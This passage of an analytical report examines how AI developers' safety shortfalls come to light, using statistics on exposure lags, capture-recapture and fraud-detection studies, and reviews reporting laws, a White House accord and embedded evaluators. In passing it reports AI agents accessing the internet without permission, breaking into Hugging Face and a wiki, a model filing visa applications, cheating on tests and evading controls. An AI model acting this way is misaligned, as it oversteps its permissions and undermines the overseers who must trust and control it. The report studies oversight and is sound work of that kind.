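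An ongoing practice gives more people a chance to speak than a single incident does. Everyone who left OpenAI while the exit terms were in force saw the paperwork, so each departure added a possible source. An intrusion that only a few security engineers know about gains no new witnesses, and may lose some as people forget details or delete messages. This suggests that practices should come out sooner, but the exit terms also forbade people to mention the terms themselves, so each new witness had a reason to keep quiet.

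Delay also has different consequences for practices and events. A practice can go on affecting people until someone exposes it, so its lag is often a fair measure of how long the harm lasted. An event is usually over by the time it becomes public, and the delay has deprived others of a warning. OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission about six and a half weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. A prompt announcement would have given Hugging Face, and every other company hosting material the agents might try to obtain, some time to prepare. It might not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI's own staff had more information than any announcement would have contained and still allowed the tests to continue.

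### Why the known lags are too short

Suppose that four new practices start each year and become public after one, two, three and four years respectively, so the true average lag is 2.5 years. An observer then lists every practice that both started and became public in the past four years.

| Practices that started | Lags the observer sees, in years | Lags of those still hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years ago | 1, 2, 3, 4 | None |
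| 3 years ago | 1, 2, 3 | 4 |
| 2 years ago | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| 1 year ago | 1 | 2, 3, 4 |

The observer sees 10 of the 16 practices. Their lags add up to 20 years, so they average 2.0 years, compared with 2.5 for all 16. The six hidden practices average 3.3 years, and they are missing because their lags are long. Statisticians call this right truncation, which means that a case enters the data only if its lag has ended by the time someone looks. Epidemiologists faced the same problem in the 1980s when they used data from patients who were already ill to estimate how long AIDS took to develop.

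Growth in the number of new practices makes the bias worse. If that number doubled every year, with the same mix of lags, most practices would be recent, and the recent ones that had already surfaced would all have short lags. The observer would see 26 of 60 practices, with an average lag of only 1.6 years. A similar bias probably affects failures involving AI agents, which companies now run in far larger numbers than in 2023.

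The eight cases in the first table fit the pattern. The two from 2022 and 2023 that can be dated took at least 15 months to become public, while none of the four from 2026 took longer than 15 weeks. Truncation alone could produce this difference, because nothing that started in May 2026 could have a lag of 15 months by December. If a hacker got into a developer's staff forum in April 2026 and the company kept quiet for as long as OpenAI did, the public would find out in July 2027. AI companies may also have become more open, or reporters faster.

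The volunteers in Axios' report went on to find more sites, so the wiki story had not covered everything there was to find.

Restricting the comparison to old cases would fix the problem in the invented example, where every practice becomes public within four years. It works less well for AI companies, because four years ago ChatGPT had only just appeared and few of today's practices existed. Statistical methods also cannot recover lags longer than the period covered by the data, or practices that never become public. The known lags are therefore best read as a lower limit on the average. Unknown start dates also tend to make the measured lags too short, since investigators often have to count from the first trace they can find.

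### How far AI moves in the meantime

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In November 2026, METR estimated that time horizons on its largely software-related tasks were doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow about 5.7-fold in nine months. A failure that takes nine months to surface may therefore involve a model that can handle an hour's work, when the latest models can handle most of a working day.

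Progress used to be slower. METR's 2025 estimate was a doubling about every seven months, which works out to about 2.4 doublings in the 17 months before the public heard about the Indian test. Information that is nine months old today is therefore about as out of date as 17-month-old information was then. Exposure would have to come about twice as fast to keep the public as well informed about current models as it was in 2024.

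The India story arrived late in this sense. By June 2024, GPT-4 had been on sale for more than a year and OpenAI had already launched GPT-4o. Even the DseWiki story, with a lag of only 15 weeks, was close to one doubling behind. Reuters published the wiki story in the same week that OpenAI unveiled its Astra model, so people were reading about how agents from the spring had behaved while deciding whether to use the new ones that autumn.

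Some information goes out of date more slowly, because a time horizon measures what a model can do, not how carefully a company treats it. A particular model's habit of cheating on tests may disappear with the next version, but managers who let one product bypass a safety board could do it again with a much stronger model. Late news about exit terms, rushed testing or weak internal controls is therefore usually more useful than late news about a model's quirks.

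### What late exposure can still change

Exposure can end a practice however long it has lasted. Soon after Vox reported on OpenAI's exit terms, OpenAI dropped them and released most former staff from them, which helped both people who had left years earlier and those about to leave. Exposure can also correct the record. Without Kokotajlo's allegation, Microsoft would probably never have checked what it had run in India, and its account of "earlier models" would have gone uncorrected.

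On September 16, twelve days after the wiki story became public, OpenAI published the disclosure framework it had promised. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* covers cases where a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend. OpenAI released it with six reports of such behaviour from the previous six months. Some of those cases might not have become public if two researchers hadn't looked for odd edits on the web.

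*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI set itself disclosure targets of six and 12 business days. The longer target is under three weeks, whereas about eleven weeks apparently passed before the public learned of the visits to DseWiki. But the framework is voluntary, and Nolan reports that no US law requires OpenAI to disclose such incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two, but to the AI Office rather than the public.

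A deadline of any length also needs a defined starting event. OpenAI would have comfortably met a 12-day target in the Hugging Face incident, even though the victim had disclosed it publicly four days before OpenAI made the connection.

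## What can be inferred from leaks, and from silence?

Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a developer has a serious, lasting safety shortfall and that it has none. A year then passes in which no shortfall at the developer becomes public. How much this should reassure the observer depends on the exposure probability, the chance that such a shortfall would have become public during that year.

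### A quiet year

Imagine 100 developers like this one, 50 with a shortfall and 50 without. If the exposure probability is 40 percent a year, 20 of the 50 shortfalls become public and 30 stay hidden. The 50 companies without a shortfall are silent too, so 30 of the 80 silent companies have one. The chance of a shortfall has fallen from 50 percent to 37.5 percent:

0.5 × (1 − 0.4) / (0.5 × (1 − 0.4) + 0.5) = 0.375

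If the exposure probability is only 4 percent, two of the 50 shortfalls become public. Of the 98 silent companies, 48 have a shortfall, or 49 percent, so the observer has learned almost nothing from their silence. If the chance of exposure stayed the same every year, it would take more than 12 quiet years at the second developer to reassure the observer as much as one quiet year at the first.

| Exposure probability | After 1 quiet year | After 3 | After 5 |
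|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent a year | 37.5% | 18% | 7% |
| 4 percent a year | 49% | 47% | 45% |
| Unknown, equally likely to be either | 44% | 35% | 31% |

The bottom row is the most realistic because nobody knows any real developer's exposure probability. Long silence could then mean either that the company has no shortfall or that its shortfalls are hard to see, and both become more likely the longer the silence lasts. After five quiet years, the chance of a shortfall is still 31 percent, four times what it would be if the company's shortfalls were known to be easy to see.

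The chance that a failure becomes public also depends on the kind of failure. Journalists noticed within days that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. If a missing document has a 95 percent chance of becoming public, silence lowers the probability that one is missing from 50 percent to about 5 percent. Since nobody has reported a missing system card at Anthropic, there is good evidence that none is missing. The lack of reports about how well Google guards its model weights is only very weak evidence that it guards them well.

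These calculations treat each year as an independent chance of exposure, which often overstates the evidence that silence provides. If everyone who knows about a practice has signed an agreement not to discuss it, a second year of silence adds less evidence than the first. The chance of exposure can also rise suddenly. For example, silence from OpenAI's former staff became more informative after May 2024, when the company released most of them from their promises not to criticise it.

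### What a single leak proves

A well-documented leak can settle whether something happened, and a single example can disprove a general claim. Microsoft's confirmation of its test in India, for instance, showed that the safety board had not reviewed every powerful model before the public used it.

One leak is weak evidence of how often shortfalls happen. Suppose each of a developer's shortfalls has a 4 percent chance of becoming public. The chance that exactly one becomes public is about 17 percent if the developer has five shortfalls, 38 percent if it has 25, and 13 percent if it has 80. A single leak is therefore compatible with either an occasional lapse or a deep-rooted problem.

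Leaked rules are better evidence of a company's general practice than leaked accounts of events. Meta's chatbot guidelines were instructions to the staff and contractors who built and trained its chatbots, so one copy was enough to show that the problem was not a single employee's mistake. The reports about GPT-4o's rushed tests concerned one model, and readers could not tell whether OpenAI had also rushed the tests of its other models. Readers can infer little about other companies from either leak.

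### Estimating the hidden cases from overlap

Ecologists have long estimated the number of fish in a lake, including those they never see, by catching some, marking and releasing them, and later catching a second batch. If half the second batch is marked, the first batch probably contained about half the fish in the lake.

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two lists to estimate how many cases are missing from both. Suppose a newspaper lists 30 safety shortfalls and a watchdog, working independently, lists 20, with 10 cases on both lists. The newspaper found half of the watchdog's cases, so it has probably found about half of all cases, which puts the estimated total at 60 (30 × 20 / 10). The two lists together contain 40 different cases, leaving an estimated 20 that neither has found.

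The calculation requires the lists to be independent, meaning that a case on one list is no more likely than other cases to be on the second. But reporters and researchers who study AI follow each other's work closely. Volunteers searched for more agent activity because they had read about DseWiki, and the watchdogs behind *The OpenAI Files* collected much of their material from news stories. Suppose the watchdog in the example found five of the 10 shared cases in news stories. It then found only 15 cases independently, five of them shared, so the estimate becomes 30 × 15 / 5 = 90. Including the copied cases would have given an estimate of 60, which is 30 too low.

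Even sources that never read each other tend to notice the same conspicuous cases. Suppose two sources each have a 50 percent chance of finding any one of 40 conspicuous shortfalls and a 5 percent chance of finding any one of 160 obscure ones. Each list will contain about 28 cases, with about 10 in common. The capture-recapture formula then gives a total of about 75, though the true number is 200.

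Statisticians who count killings have the same difficulty. *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* (Lum and Ball, 2015) re-examines a US government estimate of how many people the police had killed over eight years. Officials had two lists, with 1,681 deaths on both and 3,643 on only one. They assumed the lists were independent and estimated a total of 7,427 deaths, including 2,103 on neither list.

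The two lists were unlikely to be independent, because officials in 26 states had relied solely on the media to find deaths for one of them. A death prominent enough for the news was probably more likely to reach the other list too. Lum and Ball measured how strongly such lists depend on each other in Colombia, Guatemala, Kosovo, Sierra Leone and Syria, where researchers had three or more lists to compare. When they assumed similar dependence between the American lists, the estimated total rose to about 10,000 deaths, and the estimated number on neither list more than doubled.

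Nobody could make that correction for AI developers yet, because no similar industry has several overlapping lists that could provide a measure of dependence. The estimate can also be too high. A list of court cases and a list of missing system cards would hardly overlap, since they cover different kinds of failure. Two lists of 20 cases each, with one case in common, would give an estimate of 400, mostly because the compilers had searched differently.

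No correction for dependence can account for cases that had no chance of appearing on any list. If a few security engineers know of another 100 weaknesses and will never disclose them, the newspaper's and watchdog's lists don't change, and the estimate stays at 60.

With three or more lists, statisticians can estimate how pairs of lists depend on each other, but they still have to assume something about the cases that appear on no list. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, show that no data can test this assumption. Two models can fit the known cases equally well and produce very different totals. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues conclude that researchers who can't justify an assumption from what they know about the data should not publish an estimate.

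That advice applies to the 21 exposures listed earlier. The table gives only the first route by which each case became public, so no case appears under two routes and the formula would divide by zero. Adding every later source wouldn't help much, because most of them would have learned of the case from the first source.

### Estimating offences and detection together

Another approach is to study the people who look for violations. Suppose a regulator randomly assigns two inspectors to similar factories. One finds violations at 20 percent of the factories she visits and the other at 10 percent. The second inspector is probably missing at least half of the violations.

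Feinstein (1990) called this approach *Detection Controlled Estimation*. It uses two equations, one for whether an offence occurs and one for whether an inspector detects it, and fits both to the same data. Researchers can separate the two equations only if something affects detection but not the offence, such as which inspector happens to visit. *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Feinstein, 1989) applied this reasoning to more than 1,000 inspections by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose inspectors differed in how much they detected.

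The fullest example is *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (Feinstein 1991), which used audits of returns from 1982 and 1985 to estimate a separate detection rate for each of 43 busy examiners in each year. Differences among examiners explained at least as much of the variation in detected evasion as differences among taxpayers. The average examiner found about half the money that taxpayers had hidden. Correcting for this gave an estimate of $83.7 billion in unpaid tax for 1987, close to the $84.9 billion that the tax authority had calculated by a different method.

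The absolute numbers are less reliable than the comparisons. In the factory example, the better inspector finds violations at 20 percent of factories. If she misses nothing, 20 percent of factories break the rules, but if she misses half, 40 percent do, and the data fit both equally well. Feinstein warns that a low number of detected offences may come from many offences and poor detection, or from few offences and good detection. One of his own results also looked wrong, because examiners seemed to detect false deductions slightly less often than hidden income, although deductions leave a paper trail and should be easier to check.

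Other researchers state their assumption about detection and vary it. In *A Bayesian partial identification approach to inferring the prevalence of accounting misconduct*, Hahn, Murray and Manolopoulou (2014) started with the companies that the SEC, the US securities regulator, had cited for accounting misconduct. They assumed that the SEC catches 30 percent of offenders on average, and that the company with the most press coverage is about six times as likely to be caught as one with none. On those assumptions, no more than 15 percent of companies were engaged in misconduct. They stress that this result depends largely on the assumed average detection rate. They also tested a rival model that appears to need no such assumption, and found that it did well on simulated data that matched its equations but badly on data that did not.

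Anyone applying Feinstein's method to AI developers would have to guess how much more likely OpenAI's fame makes its shortfalls to become public, and that guess would largely determine the answer. Feinstein's data also included audits that found nothing, but nobody records how often a reporter or researcher looks into an AI company and finds nothing.

### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

Sometimes an unexpected event makes detection much more likely for one group of companies but not for another. In 2001 the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal that soon brought down its auditor, Arthur Andersen. About a fifth of large American public companies had also used Andersen and had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to look hard for problems Andersen had left. Journalists and investors were also suspicious of these companies.

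*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) used the extra scrutiny of former Andersen clients to estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden. It compared 353 of these clients with 2,404 other large companies, counting only frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Companies had therefore started these frauds before anyone knew that the extra scrutiny was coming.

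The estimate depends on the assumptions that Andersen's clients had been no more fraudulent than other companies and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of the clients' fraud. If both hold, the share of fraud that normally comes to light is the rate of exposed fraud at the other companies divided by the rate at Andersen's former clients.

Auditors helped to expose 21 frauds in the sample. The published ratio implies that seven were at former Andersen clients (2.0 percent of them) and 14 at other companies (0.6 percent). Dividing 0.6 by 2.0 gives about 0.29. Other definitions of misconduct gave different results:

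| Type of misconduct | Cases | Share that normally comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors helped to expose | 21 | 29% |
| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Securities fraud of all kinds | 63 | 47% |
| Misconduct that led to SEC enforcement | 59 | 52% |

Dyck and colleagues rely most on the top two rows, because new auditors were well placed to find those kinds of misconduct. They estimate that one-third of fraud becomes public, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 24 to 45 percent. In an average year, 3.4 percent of large companies were committing securities fraud that later became public. Dividing that figure by one-third gives the paper's best-known result, that about 10 percent were committing securities fraud. If they had used the 47 percent figure for securities fraud itself, the result would have been about 7 percent.

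They tested the assumption about Andersen's clients. Before the scandal, the clients did no worse than other companies on eight measures, including accounting scores designed to predict manipulation at companies that nobody had caught. From 2004 to 2006, when the extra attention had faded, the former clients showed no statistically significant excess of exposed misconduct. These results make it less likely that Andersen's clients were simply more dishonest than other companies.

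The estimate assumes that scrutiny exposed all the fraud at the former clients, which is almost certainly false, as Dyck and colleagues acknowledge. If some of it stayed hidden, the share of fraud that normally comes to light is even lower than a third.

The best-known criticism of the paper came from Joseph Grundfest, a former SEC commissioner, who objected that it counted "honest mistakes and differences of opinion about accounting treatment", according to Fortune (2023). Luigi Zingales described the data as covering "the universe of financial mistakes". Alexander Dyck replied in CFO Brew's *Study* (2023) that the events matter to investors whatever they are called. The paper includes a caveat that it uses the word "fraud" loosely, because the cases were settled out of court and nobody proved intent.

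Grundfest's objection weakens the claim that a tenth of large companies commit fraud. It weakens the one-third figure less, because the same definition applies to both groups of companies. It could still matter if new auditors, eager to distance themselves from Andersen, insisted on correcting accounts that another firm would have accepted. Some of the extra cases would then be disagreements over accounting, and less misconduct would have been hidden than the one-third figure suggests.

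The result has also changed. In a 2014 draft of the same paper, Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that only a quarter of frauds come to light and that one large company in seven was committing fraud. Alawadhi, Karpoff and colleagues (2020), in *The prevalence and price distorting effects of undetected financial misrepresentation*, used a prediction model on a broader set of listed companies and estimated that 22.3 percent were misrepresenting their finances. Both studies suggest that a great deal stays hidden, but their estimates of how much differ.

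Multiplying the 21 AI exposures by three would be a mistake. Large public companies are checked by auditors, a powerful regulator and lawyers who profit from finding fraud. AI developers have faced much less of this kind of checking, which suggests that a smaller share of their shortfalls comes to light. But some AI shortfalls, such as missing documents, are far easier to see than accounting fraud.

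### Sudden scrutiny of AI developers

To repeat the Andersen study, researchers would need some AI developers to come under much closer scrutiny for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. The searches that followed the Hugging Face attack only partly meet this condition, because OpenAI came under scrutiny for an attack by its own agents. A higher number of cases at OpenAI could therefore reflect worse behaviour, better detection or both.

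Anthropic is a better test, because it searched its old records after a competitor's failure. It found three break-ins in 141,006 test runs, none of which had been public. Such incidents may therefore be unlikely to become public. But three cases is a small sample. Even if each had a 63 percent chance of becoming public, all three would stay hidden about one time in twenty (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05). Recent cases have also had less time to surface, so some might have come out later. And Anthropic chose to search, so its record may not resemble that of a company that preferred not to.

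A lawsuit can give lawyers access to a developer's internal documents for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a copyright dispute over training data. If researchers could compare developers that had to hand over documents with similar ones that did not, the result would be closer to the Andersen study. However, lawyers request documents relevant to their own case, and courts often let companies keep sensitive ones confidential. As a result, records of a rushed safety test could go unread outside the case for years.

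The closest parallel to Andersen's collapse would be the sudden failure of a supplier that several developers share, such as a safety auditor. Illinois now requires independent audits, so developers may come to share auditors. Making them change auditors on a fixed schedule would be a weaker test. Dyck and colleagues point out that companies can see a mandatory change coming and adjust beforehand, whereas nobody foresaw Andersen's collapse.

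The small number of AI developers is a further obstacle. A sample of 2,757 companies produced only 21 frauds that auditors helped to expose, and there are perhaps a dozen or two frontier developers in the world. Researchers would do better to compare model releases or test runs, which number in the dozens and the hundreds of thousands. For each search they would need to know:

- who looked, what records they could see and what they were looking for
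- how many releases or runs they checked, including those where they found nothing
- when each shortfall began, and whether it was already public when they found it
- whether they found it independently or followed someone else's lead

They would also need to measure what the searchers missed. The US tax authority did this in 1976 by having a second group of examiners recheck returns that had already been thoroughly audited. The second group had records that the first had not seen, and it found considerable evasion that the first had missed.

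OpenAI and Anthropic could do something similar with the tens of thousands of incidents they are reportedly investigating. Each could give a second team full access to a random sample of its test runs, including runs its monitoring tools had not flagged. The number of incidents only the second team found would show how much the monitoring misses. The share of all the incidents that had already become public would be the first direct estimate of an exposure probability at a frontier developer, though only for failures that leave traces in the logs.

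## Can leaks serve as systematic verification?

A second search of the companies' logs would show how much their monitoring misses, but the companies would have to agree to it. Leaks are disclosures that insiders make without the company's permission. If leaks exposed safety shortfalls reliably enough, there would be less need for auditors, reporting laws and regulators.

### What verification requires

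A systematic check on developers' safety claims would have to cover every frontier developer and every important topic, including security and internal deployment. It would need a known chance of detecting a shortfall, because otherwise finding none would be little evidence that none exists. It would also have to work fast enough for someone to act on the result, produce evidence that others can verify, and be independent of the company it examines.

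| Requirement | How leaks have done |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Poor. The five insider cases among the 21 exposures concern OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and none involves internal deployment |
| Known chance of detection | None. Nobody has measured it |
| Timeliness | Poor. The insider cases with known dates took from about three months to at least 17 |
| Evidence others can check | Mixed. Meta's chatbot rules and OpenAI's exit papers were documents, but many leaks rest on anonymous accounts |
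| Independence | Fairly good. The company does not choose the source or approve the story |

The most serious of these problems is that the chance of a leak exposing any given shortfall is unknown. An annual audit known to catch most shortfalls would be slow, but a clean result would still be informative. More leaks would not reveal the chance of detection, because nobody counts the times an employee knew about a shortfall and kept quiet.

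Leaks are more independent of the company than audits it pays for. But leakers get all their information from their employer, and some are campaigning for a cause, such as slower AI development. Their cause can affect which facts they pass on, even if what they say is true.

### Patrols and fire alarms

Political scientists have long studied a similar problem in how the US Congress oversees federal agencies. Congress can't watch every agency, and it inspects them so rarely that many scholars thought it neglected the job. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) argued that Congress mostly relied on "fire alarms" rather than "police patrols". On patrol, Congress looks for violations itself, usually by reading documents, commissioning studies, making field observations and holding hearings, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. With fire alarms, Congress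 sets up a system that lets citizens and interest groups monitor the agencies, and responds when they complain.

McCubbins and Schwartz thought Congress had good reason to prefer alarms to patrols. On patrol, Congress spends much of its time examining agencies that have done nothing wrong, and it can still miss the violations that voters care about. With alarms, people with a grievance come forward at their own expense.

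Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on outsiders to report problems, needs someone to set it up. Congress did so by giving outsiders information, a right to be heard and a place to complain. An AI company's employee who calls a reporter often has none of these. California's SB 53 provides some of them by protecting certain employees and letting any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

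Alarms work well enough when someone notices the problem, is in a position to complain and can offer evidence, and when the damage can still be repaired. A missing system card meets all these conditions. Harm from a public chatbot meets some of them, but when families sue after a suicide, the damage can't be repaired. The theft of model weights meets almost none of them, since it is hard to notice and impossible to undo.

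The listener also needs a reason to believe the alarm. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) models when legislators can learn from what others tell them. Roughly, an informant is more credible if they share the listener's interests, would suffer for lying or had to give something up to speak. By this reasoning, Daniel Kokotajlo was more believable because he had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares. That risk was good evidence that he was sincere, but it couldn't show that he had every detail right. An anonymous source also takes a risk, but readers can't tell how large it is.

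### The case for leaks

Auditors usually find only what they think to look for. In 2023, an AI safety auditor would have had little reason to ask for the papers OpenAI gave departing staff. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved its chatbot rules, so an auditor who asked only whether Meta reviewed its rules would have recorded a pass, whereas the leak showed the rules themselves.

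Leaks also cost the state almost nothing. Insiders bear most of the cost through lost jobs, lost shares and legal fees, and newspapers pay for the reporting.

A company can't prepare for a leak as it would for an inspection with a known date, because it doesn't know which employee will talk. Suppose 30 people know that their company skipped a safety test, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking this within a year. The chance of at least one leak is 26 percent (1 − 0.99^30). A manager who cares about the company's reputation might run the test to avoid that risk. If this happens often, the risk of leaks prevents more shortfalls than leaks expose, but there is no record of which tests managers would otherwise have skipped.

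A leak can also start a formal inquiry with much stronger powers. After the leak at Meta, Senator Josh Hawley demanded every draft of the chatbot rules. On September 29, 2026, the *New York Times* reported on internal OpenAI emails about the months before the Hugging Face attack. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the emails indicated that executives had wanted faster testing of models, that the tests went ahead without appropriate security checks, and that the company ignored staff who raised concerns. OpenAI also faces a class action over the attack, and the lawyers in that case now know such emails exist and can ask for them.

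### How companies can respond to leaks

The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know, which deters companies from cutting corners but also gives them a reason to tell fewer people. If three employees know about the skipped test instead of 30, the chance of a leak within a year falls from 26 percent to 3 percent. It is also less likely that any of them will recognise the test as important, so secrecy can make a company less safe as well as harder for outsiders to scrutinise.

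The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted which staff could see or discuss sensitive projects, mainly because it feared espionage. Limiting access is also standard advice for protecting model weights. A company may restrict access both for security and in response to leaks, so outsiders can't tell how much of its secrecy is due to leaks.

Companies can also write less down. In August 2024 Amit Mehta, the judge in the US government's search monopoly case against Google, criticised how far the company had gone to avoid leaving a paper trail. Google had trained staff to avoid certain words, and many of its internal chats were deleted automatically after 24 hours. Google was worried about lawsuits, but an AI developer worried about leaks to the press could do the same, which would leave auditors with fewer records to read.

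Individual employees may become cautious too. *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, an economics paper that uses the Los Angeles police as its example, argues that internal monitors tend to be biased against the public the agency serves, but that outside monitoring can make staff worry too much about being investigated. A safety researcher who expects any alarming email to end up in a newspaper may likewise stop writing such emails, even though colleagues need to read them.

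The evidence that leaks make companies publish less is weaker. OpenAI and Anthropic published more about their models' misbehaviour after the exposures of summer 2026 than before. They may have expected the news to come out anyway and preferred to announce it themselves. Google and Meta were under less pressure and published much less, so the effect may depend on how likely a company thinks exposure is.

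### Reporting laws

Reporting laws could expose safety shortfalls faster and more evenly across companies, since they apply to every company above a threshold whether or not anyone there wants to talk. Their effect depends on what companies have to report.

A California Assembly analysis of SB 53 gives the law's four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gets unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
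- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception

An amendment narrowed some of the bill's categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

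The attack on Hugging Face was the law's first major test. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. The fourth category came closest to applying because OpenAI's agents got around the company's controls, but OpenAI could argue that breaking into one website didn't materially raise the risk of 50 casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to report the theft or escape of model weights within 72 hours if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no harm had followed.

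According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before asking California in August to strengthen it.

SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* explains that large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services an assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use every three months. The law lets a developer propose another reasonable schedule. This is one of the few legal checks aimed directly at internal deployment, but the state receives only a summary of the company's own assessment. Officials don't get to test the model, and if a company examines its internal use superficially, the summary will contain little information.

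The public can't read these summaries or the incident reports. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report of anonymised totals, which will be the first public result. If it shows no incidents, that will be weak evidence of safety, because the Hugging Face attack would not have counted as one.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the act with the laws in California and Illinois, which also rely on safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's most useful addition may be the specialist office, since someone has to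 understand the reports. The office must also publish an annual report, but there are no results yet.

The European Union's rules come closer to covering security failures that haven't hurt anyone. Its code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still report serious incidents under the Act itself, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that fail to do so.

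The first visible result came in September, when the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported the incident on the German wiki. This shows that developers can use the channel to report bad news, but the public learned about the report only because Reuters had already exposed the incident. The Act also applies mainly to models on the European market, so it is less clear what a developer must report about a prototype it never intends to release.

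### The White House accord

The United States government has asked companies to hire outside auditors but has not required it. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The companies committed to monitoring their models, giving the responsible staff enough power, bringing in an outside evaluator and having an independent board committee review their progress. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes that it has no means of enforcement.

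The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to some, which the White House published and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
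| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

None of these deadlines covers finishing an audit or publishing the findings. A company could meet all five without outsiders learning whether its controls work.

Auditors could still fill an important gap by examining companies that insiders and reporters rarely expose. None of the insider cases came from Google or xAI, but each would have an outside auditor. How much the auditors find will depend on their access and on who pays them. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells these assessments, so she would gain from stricter rules about who may do them. The question is still a good one, because Arthur Andersen's clients also chose and paid their auditor.

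The accord coincided with the *New York Times* story about OpenAI's emails. An auditor who saw only final test results and written policies would probably have missed the concerns OpenAI's staff had raised. One who could read internal messages and interview staff in private might have found them months earlier.

Other federal checks are under way, but the public can see little of them. In May 2026 the US standards agency announced expanded agreements under which government experts test companies' models, sometimes in classified settings (NIST, 2026). Developers often supply versions with fewer safeguards so that testers can see abilities that ordinary users can't. In August the White House talked to several developers about its framework for vetting models before release. It had no plans to publish the framework, according to Forlini (2026). There may be good reasons to keep some test questions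 secret, but outsiders can't tell what a pass means without knowing what the government tests for.

The administration also wants companies to report incidents. Its AI task force first acted in October, after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) attributes this account to a State Department spokesman. The task force told companies to report any rogue behaviour and fix it immediately. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a defence official, is building a system to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and similar problems. The task force's leaders said they would not tolerate late notification, but they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first official meeting. They have 120 days, ending in February 2027, to settle the government's approach.

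### Evaluators with staff-like access

Some researchers want outside evaluators to work inside the companies, with much the same access as senior safety staff. Koch reports that Sam Altman called this "a great idea" on September 12, 2026. Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also publicly called for embedded evaluators.

Six days after Altman's remark, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations set out what would make such evaluations credible. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks companies to:

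- choose evaluators that they don't own or do other significant business with, and never make payment depend on the findings
- bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements
- allow evaluators to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, after a time-limited process for removing sensitive details
- protect evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding
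- give them the same access to systems, data and staff as the company's own senior risk assessors

METR's six-day review of the Hugging Face attack met these conditions only in part, because OpenAI set the review's scope. A permanent evaluator could have followed the agents' activity from May, when OpenAI's staff first noticed it. Having an evaluator there would have helped only if the evaluator understood the warning signs better than the staff did.

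The second condition has another advantage. If two organisations worked separately with the same access, the overlap between their findings would indicate how many problems both had missed. That estimate would be better than one based on news stories, because the evaluators could keep their findings secret from each other until they had finished.

Evaluators with staff-like access could learn most of what leaks reveal, and sooner, but companies still decide whether to grant that access. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight. OpenAI's dismissals in October raise another doubt, since an evaluator learns little from staff who are afraid to talk. The letter's signatories recommend embedded evaluations as an addition to other oversight, not a replacement for it.

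### Random audits and outside searches

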